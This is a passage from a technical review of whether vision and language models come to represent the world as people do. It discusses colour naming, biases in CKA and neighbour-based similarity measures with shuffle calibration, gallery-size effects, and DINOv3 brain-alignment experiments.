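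GPT-4's names only partly matched people's, scoring 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. Two groups of English speakers matched each other at 0.73. GPT-4 also called 46 colours turquoise, while people called 15 turquoise. It did worse when the researchers specified the colours in scientific coordinates, which are much rarer on web pages than the six-character codes.

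This result shows that GPT-4 learned Russian naming habits, but not necessarily a Russian sense of similarity. The researchers allow for both possibilities. Russian speakers are faster at telling two blues apart when the blues have different names, which suggests that language affects perception. But speakers of different languages could also share one colour space and divide it into names at different points. Asking the models to rate the similarity of the same blues in both languages would help to show which possibility applies to them.

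Models' errors give mixed evidence for this view. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews several errors that people and models share. Both are more likely to accept a logical argument if they agree with its conclusion. GPT-4's probability estimates, like people's, break the rules of probability in systematic ways. But the review also describes errors that probably have another cause. Models that process images and text together sometimes mix up the features of several objects, reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. People do this too, and Ku and colleagues attribute it to processing many objects at once, which would affect any system that works this way. Language models also expect people to choose between gambles far more rationally than they do, a mistake that simple imitation of human behaviour would not produce.

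The prediction about rare subjects has clearer support, though mostly from tasks other than judging similarity. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. This is presumably because people write "30" more often, since 29 letters are not inherently so much harder to count. The low correlations for taste and timbre also fit the prediction if people write less precisely about flavours and instruments than about colours. But without a noise ceiling for those two senses, the cause could equally be noisy human data. Abdou and colleagues' finding that text models place warm colours more accurately than cool ones is more relevant, since people talk more precisely about the colours of warm-coloured things.

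### Descriptions also depend on the world

One reply is that people's descriptions reflect real similarities between things. People call two birds snowy owls because the birds are alike, so a model that learns from captions may be learning about owls through people's descriptions of them. Simkova and colleagues think the judgements of pictures and of captions in their study agree because both reflect stable relations in the external world. The pixel experiment of Huh and colleagues supports this interpretation, since it recovered a rough version of the layout of colours in human perception without using any words.

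Some evidence fits both views equally well. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organize concepts much as knowledge bases such as WikiData do, and that the match is closer for larger and better models. A knowledge base records both facts about the world and human decisions about how to sort them, so either could explain the match.

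Human similarity judgements may come partly from language. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people acquire concepts from patterns of words as well as from seeing and handling things. People blind from birth, for example, can know a lot about how colours relate to one another. Text could therefore be a source of similarity judgements for both people and models, as well as a record of what people see.

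The reply is weakest where the world supports more than one grouping. The four owls resemble one another both by species and by pose, and captions determine which resemblance counts. A defender of the world-structure view can answer that species is the more useful grouping for any learner, because it predicts plumage, diet and habitat, while pose predicts little beyond the next few seconds. That answer is plausible for owls but much less so for the boundary between *sinij* and *goluboj*, since English speakers manage well without it.

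## The view that much of the reported agreement comes from the measures

A similarity score can rise because two representations have become more alike, but also because the networks are bigger, the researchers searched more layers, or the test items were easy to tell apart. Sceptics argue that these other causes explain much of the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported. Most of their evidence comes from comparing models with each other, so it counts more directly against the Platonic representation hypothesis than against the finding that models partly match human judgement.

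### Width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić examine centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole similarity tables. Let $X$ hold one network's representations of $n$ items, one item per row, and let $Y$ hold the other network's. After subtracting the average from each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

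where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two representations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale score 1. One might expect two unrelated representations to score 0, but they usually score more.

Suppose both networks output $d$ independent random numbers for each item. The entries of $X^\top Y$ average zero, but their squares do not, and the score sums $d^2$ of these squares. The chance score is therefore of the order of $d/n$ when $d$ is small compared with $n$. For random numbers from a bell curve, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$ at any width $d$. With 1,024 items, the chance score is about 0.01 for a width of 10, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance scores are lower, but these scores still tend to rise with width.

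Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Each item is therefore similar to itself and to almost nothing else, so the similarity tables of any two such representations look much the same. Larger models tend to be wider, so CKA can grow with model size even if the models have no more in common. The problem remains when the representations do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA is, say, 0.25, the estimate from a fixed number of items still drifts towards 1 as the width increases.

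This problem barely affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score, because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on the width. RSA leaves out each item's similarity to itself, and in simulations with unrelated data its scores stayed below 0.1, while CKA approached 0.8.

Depth causes a separate problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A network with 25 layers and one with 40 give 1,000 pairs to choose from. If $M$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ their average chance score and $\sigma$ a measure of its spread, then for some constant $C$

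$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best chance score}]\le \mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

The best of 4 independent scores drawn from a bell curve is about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so picking a model's best layer inflates its score by less than this, but deeper models still get more chances at a high score.

### Shuffling the pairs

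The remedy is to keep both sets of representations and shuffle which caption goes with which image. This destroys any real relationship but leaves the width, the depth and the number of items as they were. A few hundred shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. With $c$ for the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

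After calibration with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. If researchers report the best score among many layer pairs, they have to apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the best score again, because calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest score doesn't remove the inflation caused by the search.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the captioned Wikipedia images from the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. It reduced the correlation for a measure of how closely one set of points can be rotated onto the other from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration,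 so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how near they were.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which also requires the distances to agree. Most of the original evidence still holds, because Huh and colleagues relied on the neighbour score and had found only a weak trend with CKA. Their mathematical argument loses more support, because it implies that networks agree on all the similarities.

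### Is the global agreement really gone?

Shi and colleagues think the correction may remove too much. The best shuffled score comes from the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that agrees best on the real data. One layer with a high chance level can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without using their match to the image model. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

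The comparison between the neighbour score and CKA is also mismatched, because the neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this difference from the one between local and global structure. For each model, they connected all 1,024 items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. They then counted the links shared by the image model's tree and the language model's tree. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

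They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between models. At one setting, a 10% mismatch in length removed about 60% of the credit. Agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for tree links, and stricter settings also flattened the trend with model size. On this account, models share the pattern of relations but differ in distances at both scales.

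The evidence for the global half of that claim is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score. Models share more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but nobody has shown that larger models share more of them.

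### What a gallery of 1,024 items can test

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other photographs of vehicles, and the nearest neighbours of its caption may be the captions of those same photographs. The models agree because the collection contains no closer matches. Among millions of items, the image model might find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, which would be different items even though both are good matches.

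Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the gallery, which is the collection where the models look for neighbours. They compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

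When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the gallery, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew. In a gallery of 15 million, that means comparing sets of 150,000 neighbours.

Chance levels are too small to account for the fall. It also persisted in galleries of up to a million items when the researchers chose new layers for each gallery size, and when they used other models. Many of the matches that remained in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

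Koepke and colleagues read this as evidence that image and language models share broad categories and little else, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They add that the "local" neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are also the closest 1% of a small collection, so the agreement that remained after calibration was coarse too.

Shi and colleagues attribute the same numbers at least partly to scale. As the gallery grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so smaller differences between the two spaces can change which items they are. Similarly, two maps with errors of a kilometre would agree on which towns are nearest to a village but not on which houses are nearest to a given house. Comparing ten neighbours in a larger gallery is therefore a stricter test, and a lower score on it does not show that the models have less in common than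 the test with the smaller gallery suggested.

These readings are compatible and differ mainly on whether models that agree on broad groupings but not on fine detail have converged. Comparisons within one kind of data support Koepke and colleagues on an important point. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large galleries, which shows that models can agree on fine detail, though image-text pairs do not.

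Comparisons between two models of the same kind have an advantage, though, because two language models receive the same caption and two image models receive the same pixels, whereas a caption leaves out much of its image. To test whether this missing detail explained the lower agreement between image and language models, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew. On ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, well below the level between two image models. With 500-word descriptions, the similarity tables of the image and language models had a correlation of 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each, and 0.55 when they kept everything. In the smaller directions, each model had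 consistent structure that the other did not match.

### Noisy captions and newer models

Some measurement errors make agreement look too low. Five people who describe one photograph write five different captions, and a language model places each at a different point. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats these differences as noise and splits the observed score into

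$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\cdot A_{\text{image}}\cdot A_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the alignment between the average image and text representations of each scene. The image and text factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how reliably a single image or caption reflects its scene's average. With an underlying alignment of 0.5, an image factor of 1 and a text factor of 0.6, a study with one caption per image will report an alignment of 0.3.

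Kutlu checked the model on 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. An estimate from two captions per clip predicted the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions with a mean error of at most 0.004. The correction also changed how the language models ranked. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw score than every language model with 7 billion, but after correction it scored below the Pythia family of models on the video clips. Differences in raw scores between language models thus partly reflect how sensitive the models are to wording. The corrected score still concerns the average human caption rather than the scene itself, because anything that all the describers tend to mention counts as signal, whether it comes from the structure of the world or from their habits of description.

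Caption quality may also explain a disagreement about recent models. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models and found that agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among the strongest recent ones, even as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The earlier trend of agreement rising with performance partly continued for tests closer to next-word prediction.

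Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a clearer trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and agreement with the image model DINOv3 was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. With only 21 models, however, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 could be due to chance. Agreement also correlated with scores on a science exam, at 0.73, but not with scores on a test of arithmetic word problems. These results all used ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they concern coarse agreement.

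The same study makes the size of the scores easier to judge. On two sets of human-written captions, separately trained image and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours. CLIP's image and text encoders shared fewer, although they were trained to match images with captions. Models trained on the same kind of data shared about 50%. The image-text agreement appeared mainly in the later layers, and about 100 dimensions captured most of it, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120.

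### Two stronger claims

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align image and text spaces, however large the models become. Their main theorem concerns concepts with vectors $v_i$ in one space and $w_i$ in the other. A linear map that takes every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists if and only if

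$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

for every choice of numbers $a_i$. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first space, for example, the same must hold in the second.

Gideoni and colleagues then show that text and image models represent the relations between items differently. For one pair of bird photographs, the captions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the images −0.06. On analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. They attribute these differences to the data, since a picture of a city does not show which country it is in, and so expect the differences to persist at any scale.

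The theorem requires exact equality, but analogies in real models are only approximate. The condition is also easy to meet in a wide enough space. If the first space has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, the concepts' vectors can be linearly independent. When they are, no nontrivial sum of them is zero, so an exact map always exists, even to random points. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points to the related result that measures that ignore invertible linear maps cannot distinguish representations once the width reaches the number of items. The important test in practice is whether a map works for concepts that were not used to fit it.

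Gideoni and colleagues also tested this. They connected an image classifier to a language model and left concepts such as pizza and umbrella out of the paired training data, although each model had already learned them separately. The combined model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. This is good evidence that the two models' representations do not align closely, but weaker evidence against partial alignment, which Gideoni and colleagues accept is likely.

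*Convergence Without Understanding* makes the other strong claim, that untrained language models have higher CKA with one another than trained ones do. The main comparison uses no shuffled baseline, and width could inflate the scores of both groups. But width cannot explain the neighbour scores, which were also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Untrained networks of similar design evidently arrange the same inputs in similar ways, perhaps because they place texts with the same words close together.

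This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score between two language models as proof that they have learned the same thing. It doesn't show that trained models share only what their design gave them, because training may replace that common structure with another. Chen and Bonner's results suggest that this happens in vision, where the dimensions shared by trained networks differed from those shared by untrained ones.

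### How much of this applies to people

Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy avoids the problem of width because its chance level is one third whether a representation has ten dimensions or ten thousand. Its noise ceiling is also known. Picking the best-scoring layer inflates the score little when there are millions of triplets. It could matter more for RSA on small sets, such as the 48 objects that Du and colleagues used, because chance correlations vary more there.

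The point about coarse structure does apply to THINGS. It has 1,854 categories, about the same size as the collection Koepke and colleagues criticise, and most random triplets contain three quite different objects. Only a few percent include two objects so similar that one is among the other's closest 1%. A good score therefore shows that a network separates animals from furniture roughly as people do, but it is little evidence of whether the network arranges breeds of dog as they would.

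Fitted measures can also make a partial overlap between a network and the brain look like a full one. An encoding score may rest on thousands of weights for each voxel, fitted on a few thousand images or fewer. Testing on new images guards against pure memorisation, and a map fitted to shuffled brain responses would predict nothing. But if only 50 of a network's 1,000 numbers carry what a brain region responds to, the fitted map can give no weight to the other 950, even if they dominate the network's own similarity structure. A linear probe fitted to human triplet judgements can do the same.

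### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Even a correctly measured high score may not mean that a network and a brain respond to the same features, as Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In ordinary photographs, many features occur together. If a brain region responds to the shape of a cat and a network responds to its fur, the network will still predict the region's activity, because nearly every picture with the shape also has the fur. An image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would separate the two. Bowers and colleagues object that the standard comparisons rarely include such tests, and that networks reproduce very few of the results psychologists have obtained by varying one feature at a time.

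*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a philosophical version of the problem, taken from Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, the correlation alone does not show whether it represents dogs or something broader. That depends on the state's role in the rest of the system, which a similarity score does not measure.

In a reply to Bowers and colleagues in the same journal, James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues argued that a scientific account of vision needs models that can process any image, along with a common scheme for evaluating them. In another, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network counts against that network and not the whole approach. These are reasonable answers to the broader charge that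 neural networks are poor models of human vision, but they leave the narrower problem that a network that relies on fur and one that relies on shape can get the same score on ordinary photographs of cats.

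## What controlled comparisons show about model size, training images and objective

The four explanations make different predictions about what should make a model more human-like. If good learners converge on the structure of the world, larger and more capable models should match people better, whatever their objective. If natural images shaped both human vision and the networks, the kind of images a model is trained on should matter most. If the match comes from human choices in the data, the images should matter too, but mainly because of how people selected and described them. And if much of the agreement comes from how researchers measure it, the importance of each factor should change with the measure.

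Comparing existing models rarely shows whether size, training images or objective accounts for their alignment with humans, because a larger model usually also has more training data and a newer training method. The most informative studies vary one of these factors and hold the others fixed, or nearly so.

### Accuracy, depth and objective

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks' ImageNet accuracy with their zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. The correlation was 0.099, so how well a network classifies objects barely predicts how well it matches human similarity judgements. After linear probing, the correlation was still only about 0.22.

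The triplet format does not explain this. The researchers built a second odd-one-out test from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Two pictures in each triplet came from one broad category, such as vehicles, and the third came from another, so category labels rather than human judgement determined the right answer. Models' accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy.

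Depth made no difference when the training method stayed the same. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers from one source all scored 56% after a linear probe. A ResNet-152 from another source classified ImageNet images more accurately (82.3% against 79.3%) but scored only 50.7%, so something in its training evidently mattered more than depth.

The objective had a much larger effect. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s that learned from ImageNet photographs:

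| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Odd-one-out, zero-shot (%) | Odd-one-out, after linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (reassemble shuffled pieces) | 48.6 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| RotNet (detect how a picture is rotated) | 54.9 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| SwAV (match two views, no mismatched pairs) | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Barlow Twins (match two views, no mismatched pairs) | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
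| SimCLR (match two views, with mismatched pairs) | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| MoCo-v2 (match two views, with mismatched pairs) | 66.4 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| Labels, standard loss | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Labels, cosine loss | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |

SimCLR and MoCo-v2 match people better than SwAV and Barlow Twins, although they are worse at recognising objects. The networks come from several research groups, so other training settings vary too, but a stricter comparison also found better recognition alongside a poorer match to people. Label smoothing, a small change to the standard loss that stops a classifier from becoming too confident, raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, to 77.6%, but lowered zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%. This is probably because it trains the network to treat all wrong answers as equally unlikely, such as "leopard" and "lorry" for a picture of a cat.

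These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that better learners should be more human-like whatever their objective. They are easier to reconcile with the PMI argument of Huh and colleagues, because its proof covers learners that contrast real pairs with random ones, as SimCLR and MoCo-v2 do. But the proof doesn't cover the classifiers, which match people at least as well.

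### Larger and different image collections

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested pairs of vision transformers that differed mainly in their training images. Moving from the usual 1,000-category ImageNet to a larger version with about 21,000 categories raised ViT-B/16's zero-shot score from 38.3% to 44.6% and its score after a linear probe from 50.5% to 56.5%. But more images do not always help, as the bigger ViT-L/16 gained nothing after a probe (51.4% and 51.3%).

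The best scores, 60% to 61.5% after a linear probe, came from models with far larger training sets. Most of these models learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images. One scored 61.2% after learning from about three billion images sorted into some 30,000 categories, so a model can reach this range without captions. On easy triplets, where people almost always agree, most of these models nearly always gave the human answer, while networks trained on ImageNet still gave a different answer 10% to 30% of the time.

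Further growth in the data hardly helped. The best version of CLIP, trained on 400 million images, reached 61.1%, and BASIC, trained on 6.6 billion, reached 61.2%. The noise ceiling is about 67%, so both models could still improve. Their similar scores could mean that they have converged on a common structure that differs slightly from the human one.

EcoSet was designed to bring networks closer to human perception than ImageNet does by improving the kind of images used, not the number. On the odd-one-out task it did the opposite. After a linear probe, AlexNet scored 53.8% when trained on ImageNet and 51.3% when trained on EcoSet. This counts mildly against the view that natural images explain the match with human perception, but the comparison covers only three EcoSet networks, and EcoSet still consists of labelled photographs of objects, which differ from what people see all day.

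The training images may also explain some failures. Large areas of the human visual cortex respond to bodies, but the self-supervised network that Prince and colleagues trained on ImageNet developed very few units that did. They suggest that ImageNet has too little variety in body poses and social interactions.

### One model family, trained from scratch

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying the model size, the length of training and the kind of image. DINOv3 needs no labels or captions, so they could use images of any kind.

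They compared the models with two sets of brain recordings from people looking at photographs, one made with functional MRI and the other with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second. They computed three scores. The encoding score was a correlation. The spatial score is high if a model's early layers best predict regions near the primary visual cortex and its later layers best predict regions further away. The temporal score is high if early layers best predict early brain responses and later layers best predict late ones.

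Four models of different sizes, all trained on the same 1.7 billion images, had these average encoding scores:

| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores are low partly because they average over the whole cortex, much of which responds weakly to pictures. In the best voxel, the correlation for the main DINOv3 model was 0.45. All the differences between model sizes are statistically reliable, but a fiftyfold increase in parameters raised the score by only 11%. The gain was largest in higher-level regions, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex, and small in early visual areas.

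Training mattered much more. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. The 0.09 is lower than the score of even the smallest model in the table. Raugel and colleagues left the 7-billion model out of their size comparison, so it is unclear whether the two sets of scores are comparable or whether the benefit of size stops somewhere above a billion parameters.

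Brain-like features appeared in a consistent order. The temporal score reached half its final value after 0.7% of training, the encoding score after about 2% and the spatial score after 4%. The model matched early visual areas first and prefrontal areas last. The time a region took to reach half its final encoding score correlated with its distance from the primary visual cortex (0.91). Regions that the model matched later also tend to grow more between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). These correlations cover at most about 15 regions, and many properties of the cortex change together from back to front, so the correlations are weak evidence that the model and children learn in the same way. The order fits the idea that common, simple regularities are learned first, as in the linear network of Benjamin and colleagues.

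To compare image types, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter model on 10 million images each. One was trained on a sample of DINOv3's usual images, which are mostly photographs people took of their surroundings, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest encoding, spatial and temporal scores. Its encoding advantage held in every region studied, including the primary visual cortex.

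We would expect this result if natural images shaped human vision, and it is hard to explain if learners converge on the same structure whatever images they learn from. The other two copies partly succeeded, which suggests that some useful regularities, perhaps edges and textures, occur in almost any kind of image.

Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers in the scanner looked at ordinary photographs, which resembled one model's training set but not the others'. A network trained only on cell images may represent photographs badly without being less brain-like in how it processes images generally. Recording people's responses to satellite and cell images would help to separate these possibilities. The experiment also can't distinguish the effects of natural scene statistics from those of photographers' habits, because ordinary photographs reflect both.

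### Different networks, similar brain scores

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared subsets of 224 existing models, chosen to differ in one respect at a time. Convolutional networks predicted brain activity about as well as transformers. Models trained only on images did about as well as models trained on images with text, which gives little support to the idea that captions are essential. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect, and on this point the study agrees with Raugel and colleagues.

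Many of the models in Conwell and colleagues' study predicted brain responses equally well, although their representations clearly differed. The researchers suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) had earlier reported a similar result with nine architectures.

The zero-shot odd-one-out test uses the network's similarities as they are, whereas an encoding score lets the researcher reweight them. This may explain why the objective matters so much for odd-one-out judgements and so little for encoding scores. It can't be the whole reason, because the gap between SimCLR and Barlow Twins remained when a linear probe was used. The two studies also compared different objectives. Conwell and colleagues compared image-only with image-text training, so their finding is little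 guide to older methods such as Jigsaw.

Models with equal encoding scores can also differ in organisation. According to *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024), the layers of many models follow the brain's hierarchy less closely as the models get larger, though CLIP is an exception. In the DINOv3 family, larger models had somewhat higher spatial scores, so the effect of size on organisation seems to depend on how the model learned.

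### Performance and brain similarity in 630 models

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that better models are more brain-like. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The language models received a caption of each photograph instead of the image. The researchers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which does not require fitting a map from model to brain.

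Similarity to the brain correlated with ImageNet accuracy among the vision models (0.53) and with a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests among the language models (0.89). The Platonic hypothesis predicts this pattern. Similarity was measured without a fitted map, so one of the usual objections does not apply.

But these were off-the-shelf models, so accuracy varied along with training data, design and age. A correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in brain similarity, and better training images could raise both. Centred kernel alignment can also rise with the width of a representation, which could contribute to the result for language models, since the larger ones tend to be wider. And a language model that extracts more from a caption will represent it more like a brain represents the picture, whether the model's knowledge of scenes reflects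 the world or the way people describe it.

Shen and colleagues also followed several models through training. In language models, brain similarity levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final values. The 2025 version of the paper suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. The 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* more cautiously calls them a correlate of learning that emerges early. It adds a statistical test in which earlier brain similarity predicted later performance better than earlier performance predicted later brain similarity. A common cause could still explain this result. For example, a network might learn general features early and need longer to turn them into correct answers.

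However, an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session states that recent networks with human-level accuracy are no better than networks from a decade ago at predicting human perception or activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual pathway. Both findings could be true if similarity to the brain rises with accuracy among weak models and then levels off or falls, as Kumar and colleagues found for distorted image patches.

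### Ingredients of language models

Language models come in a wider range of sizes than vision models, and Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 of them, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 THINGS objects and asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" From the answers they placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space. They then moved, rotated and rescaled this space as a whole to fit the human one as closely as possible, and computed

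$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the human position of object $i$, $\hat m_i$ is the model's position after the fit and $\bar h$ is the average human position. A perfect match scores 1. The fit is much less flexible than a linear probe, because it can't stretch some dimensions and shrink others.

Taken alone, parameter count had a correlation of 0.45 with this score, and the amount of training text had one of 0.33. Studdiford and colleagues then put all the factors into one regression that also accounted for differences between model families. In that regression, parameter count no longer helped predict the score. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Wider layers and a longer maximum input also predicted a better match. Training on images predicted a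 slightly worse one, but the set contained few such models. Instruction tuning was again important when the researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words.

The finding suggests that width matters more than total parameter count in language models, not that size is irrelevant. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width, so a regression that includes width already accounts for much of the difference in size between models.

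The effect of instruction tuning can also be explained in more than one way. Tuning may bring a model's concepts closer to people's, perhaps because the tuning data contain human-written answers and preferences. But models without it are built to continue text, not to answer questions, so some of their choices may be failures to do the task. Two further results suggest that capability isn't the main factor. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that score far lower on reasoning tests. FastText, a simple older method that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it, did notably well for its size. Its score supports the view that text already contains much of the human similarity structure.

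### Why the findings about size differ

Studies can accurately report either that size matters or that it does not, because the effect is small and some tests can detect smaller effects than others. Raugel and colleagues varied only size, so they could detect a difference of 0.002. The models of Muttenthaler and colleagues varied in many other ways, and a change of training method could move the score by five points, so a small effect of size would be easy to miss. There is still a hint of this effect in their results, where five versions of CLIP built on increasingly large ResNets scored 59.9%, 60.2%, 60.4%, 60.9% and 61.1% after a linear probe.

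A fitted map can reverse the direction of a trend, even with the same models and human answers. Among the image-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy, but slightly higher odd-one-out accuracy with a linear probe. The more accurate models apparently contain a little more of the information behind human judgements, but that information has less effect on the similarities computed directly from their representations. Larger models also tend to have longer representations, which give a fitted map more numbers to combine, so encoding scores and linear probes are more likely than zero-shot tests to favour larger models.

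The effect of model size also depends on which brain region or human behaviour the model is compared with. Larger DINOv3 models gained most in alignment with higher-level brain regions and least with early visual areas. On distorted image patches, very deep classifiers match people less well than shallow ones.

The question for the Platonic hypothesis is whether the small benefit of size would eventually add up to a large one. Each step in the DINOv3 table multiplies the parameters by about four, but the gains in score shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. Increasing scale further may do little to make models more human-like, or the scores may only be approaching the limit set by noise in the recordings. The odd-one-out results are less ambiguous because their noise ceiling is known. The best vision models on that task levelled off about six points below the ceiling, despite very different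 amounts of training data.

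## Whether the match needs human captions, labels or chosen photographs

People contribute to a vision network's training by writing captions, assigning category labels and choosing what to photograph. If a network trained without any of these contributions matched people as closely as CLIP does, human judgement in the data could not be the main reason for the match. Several experiments have removed captions or labels while keeping the images the same. Removing the influence of people's choices about what to photograph is harder, and work on it is at an earlier stage.

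ImageNet labels are in effect very short captions, so a classifier trained on them is not free of language, though many studies that compare it with CLIP treat it as if it were. For example, people decided that ImageNet should have separate categories for more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network trained on the labels learns that division. A self-supervised network such as SimCLR is a better control, although it too usually learns from photographs that people collected to illustrate the labels.

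Removing the labels from those photographs weakens the match only a little, since SimCLR, which trains without labels, came close to the standard classifier in the odd-one-out comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether full captions add something that neither labels nor images provide.

### CLIP and the visual cortex

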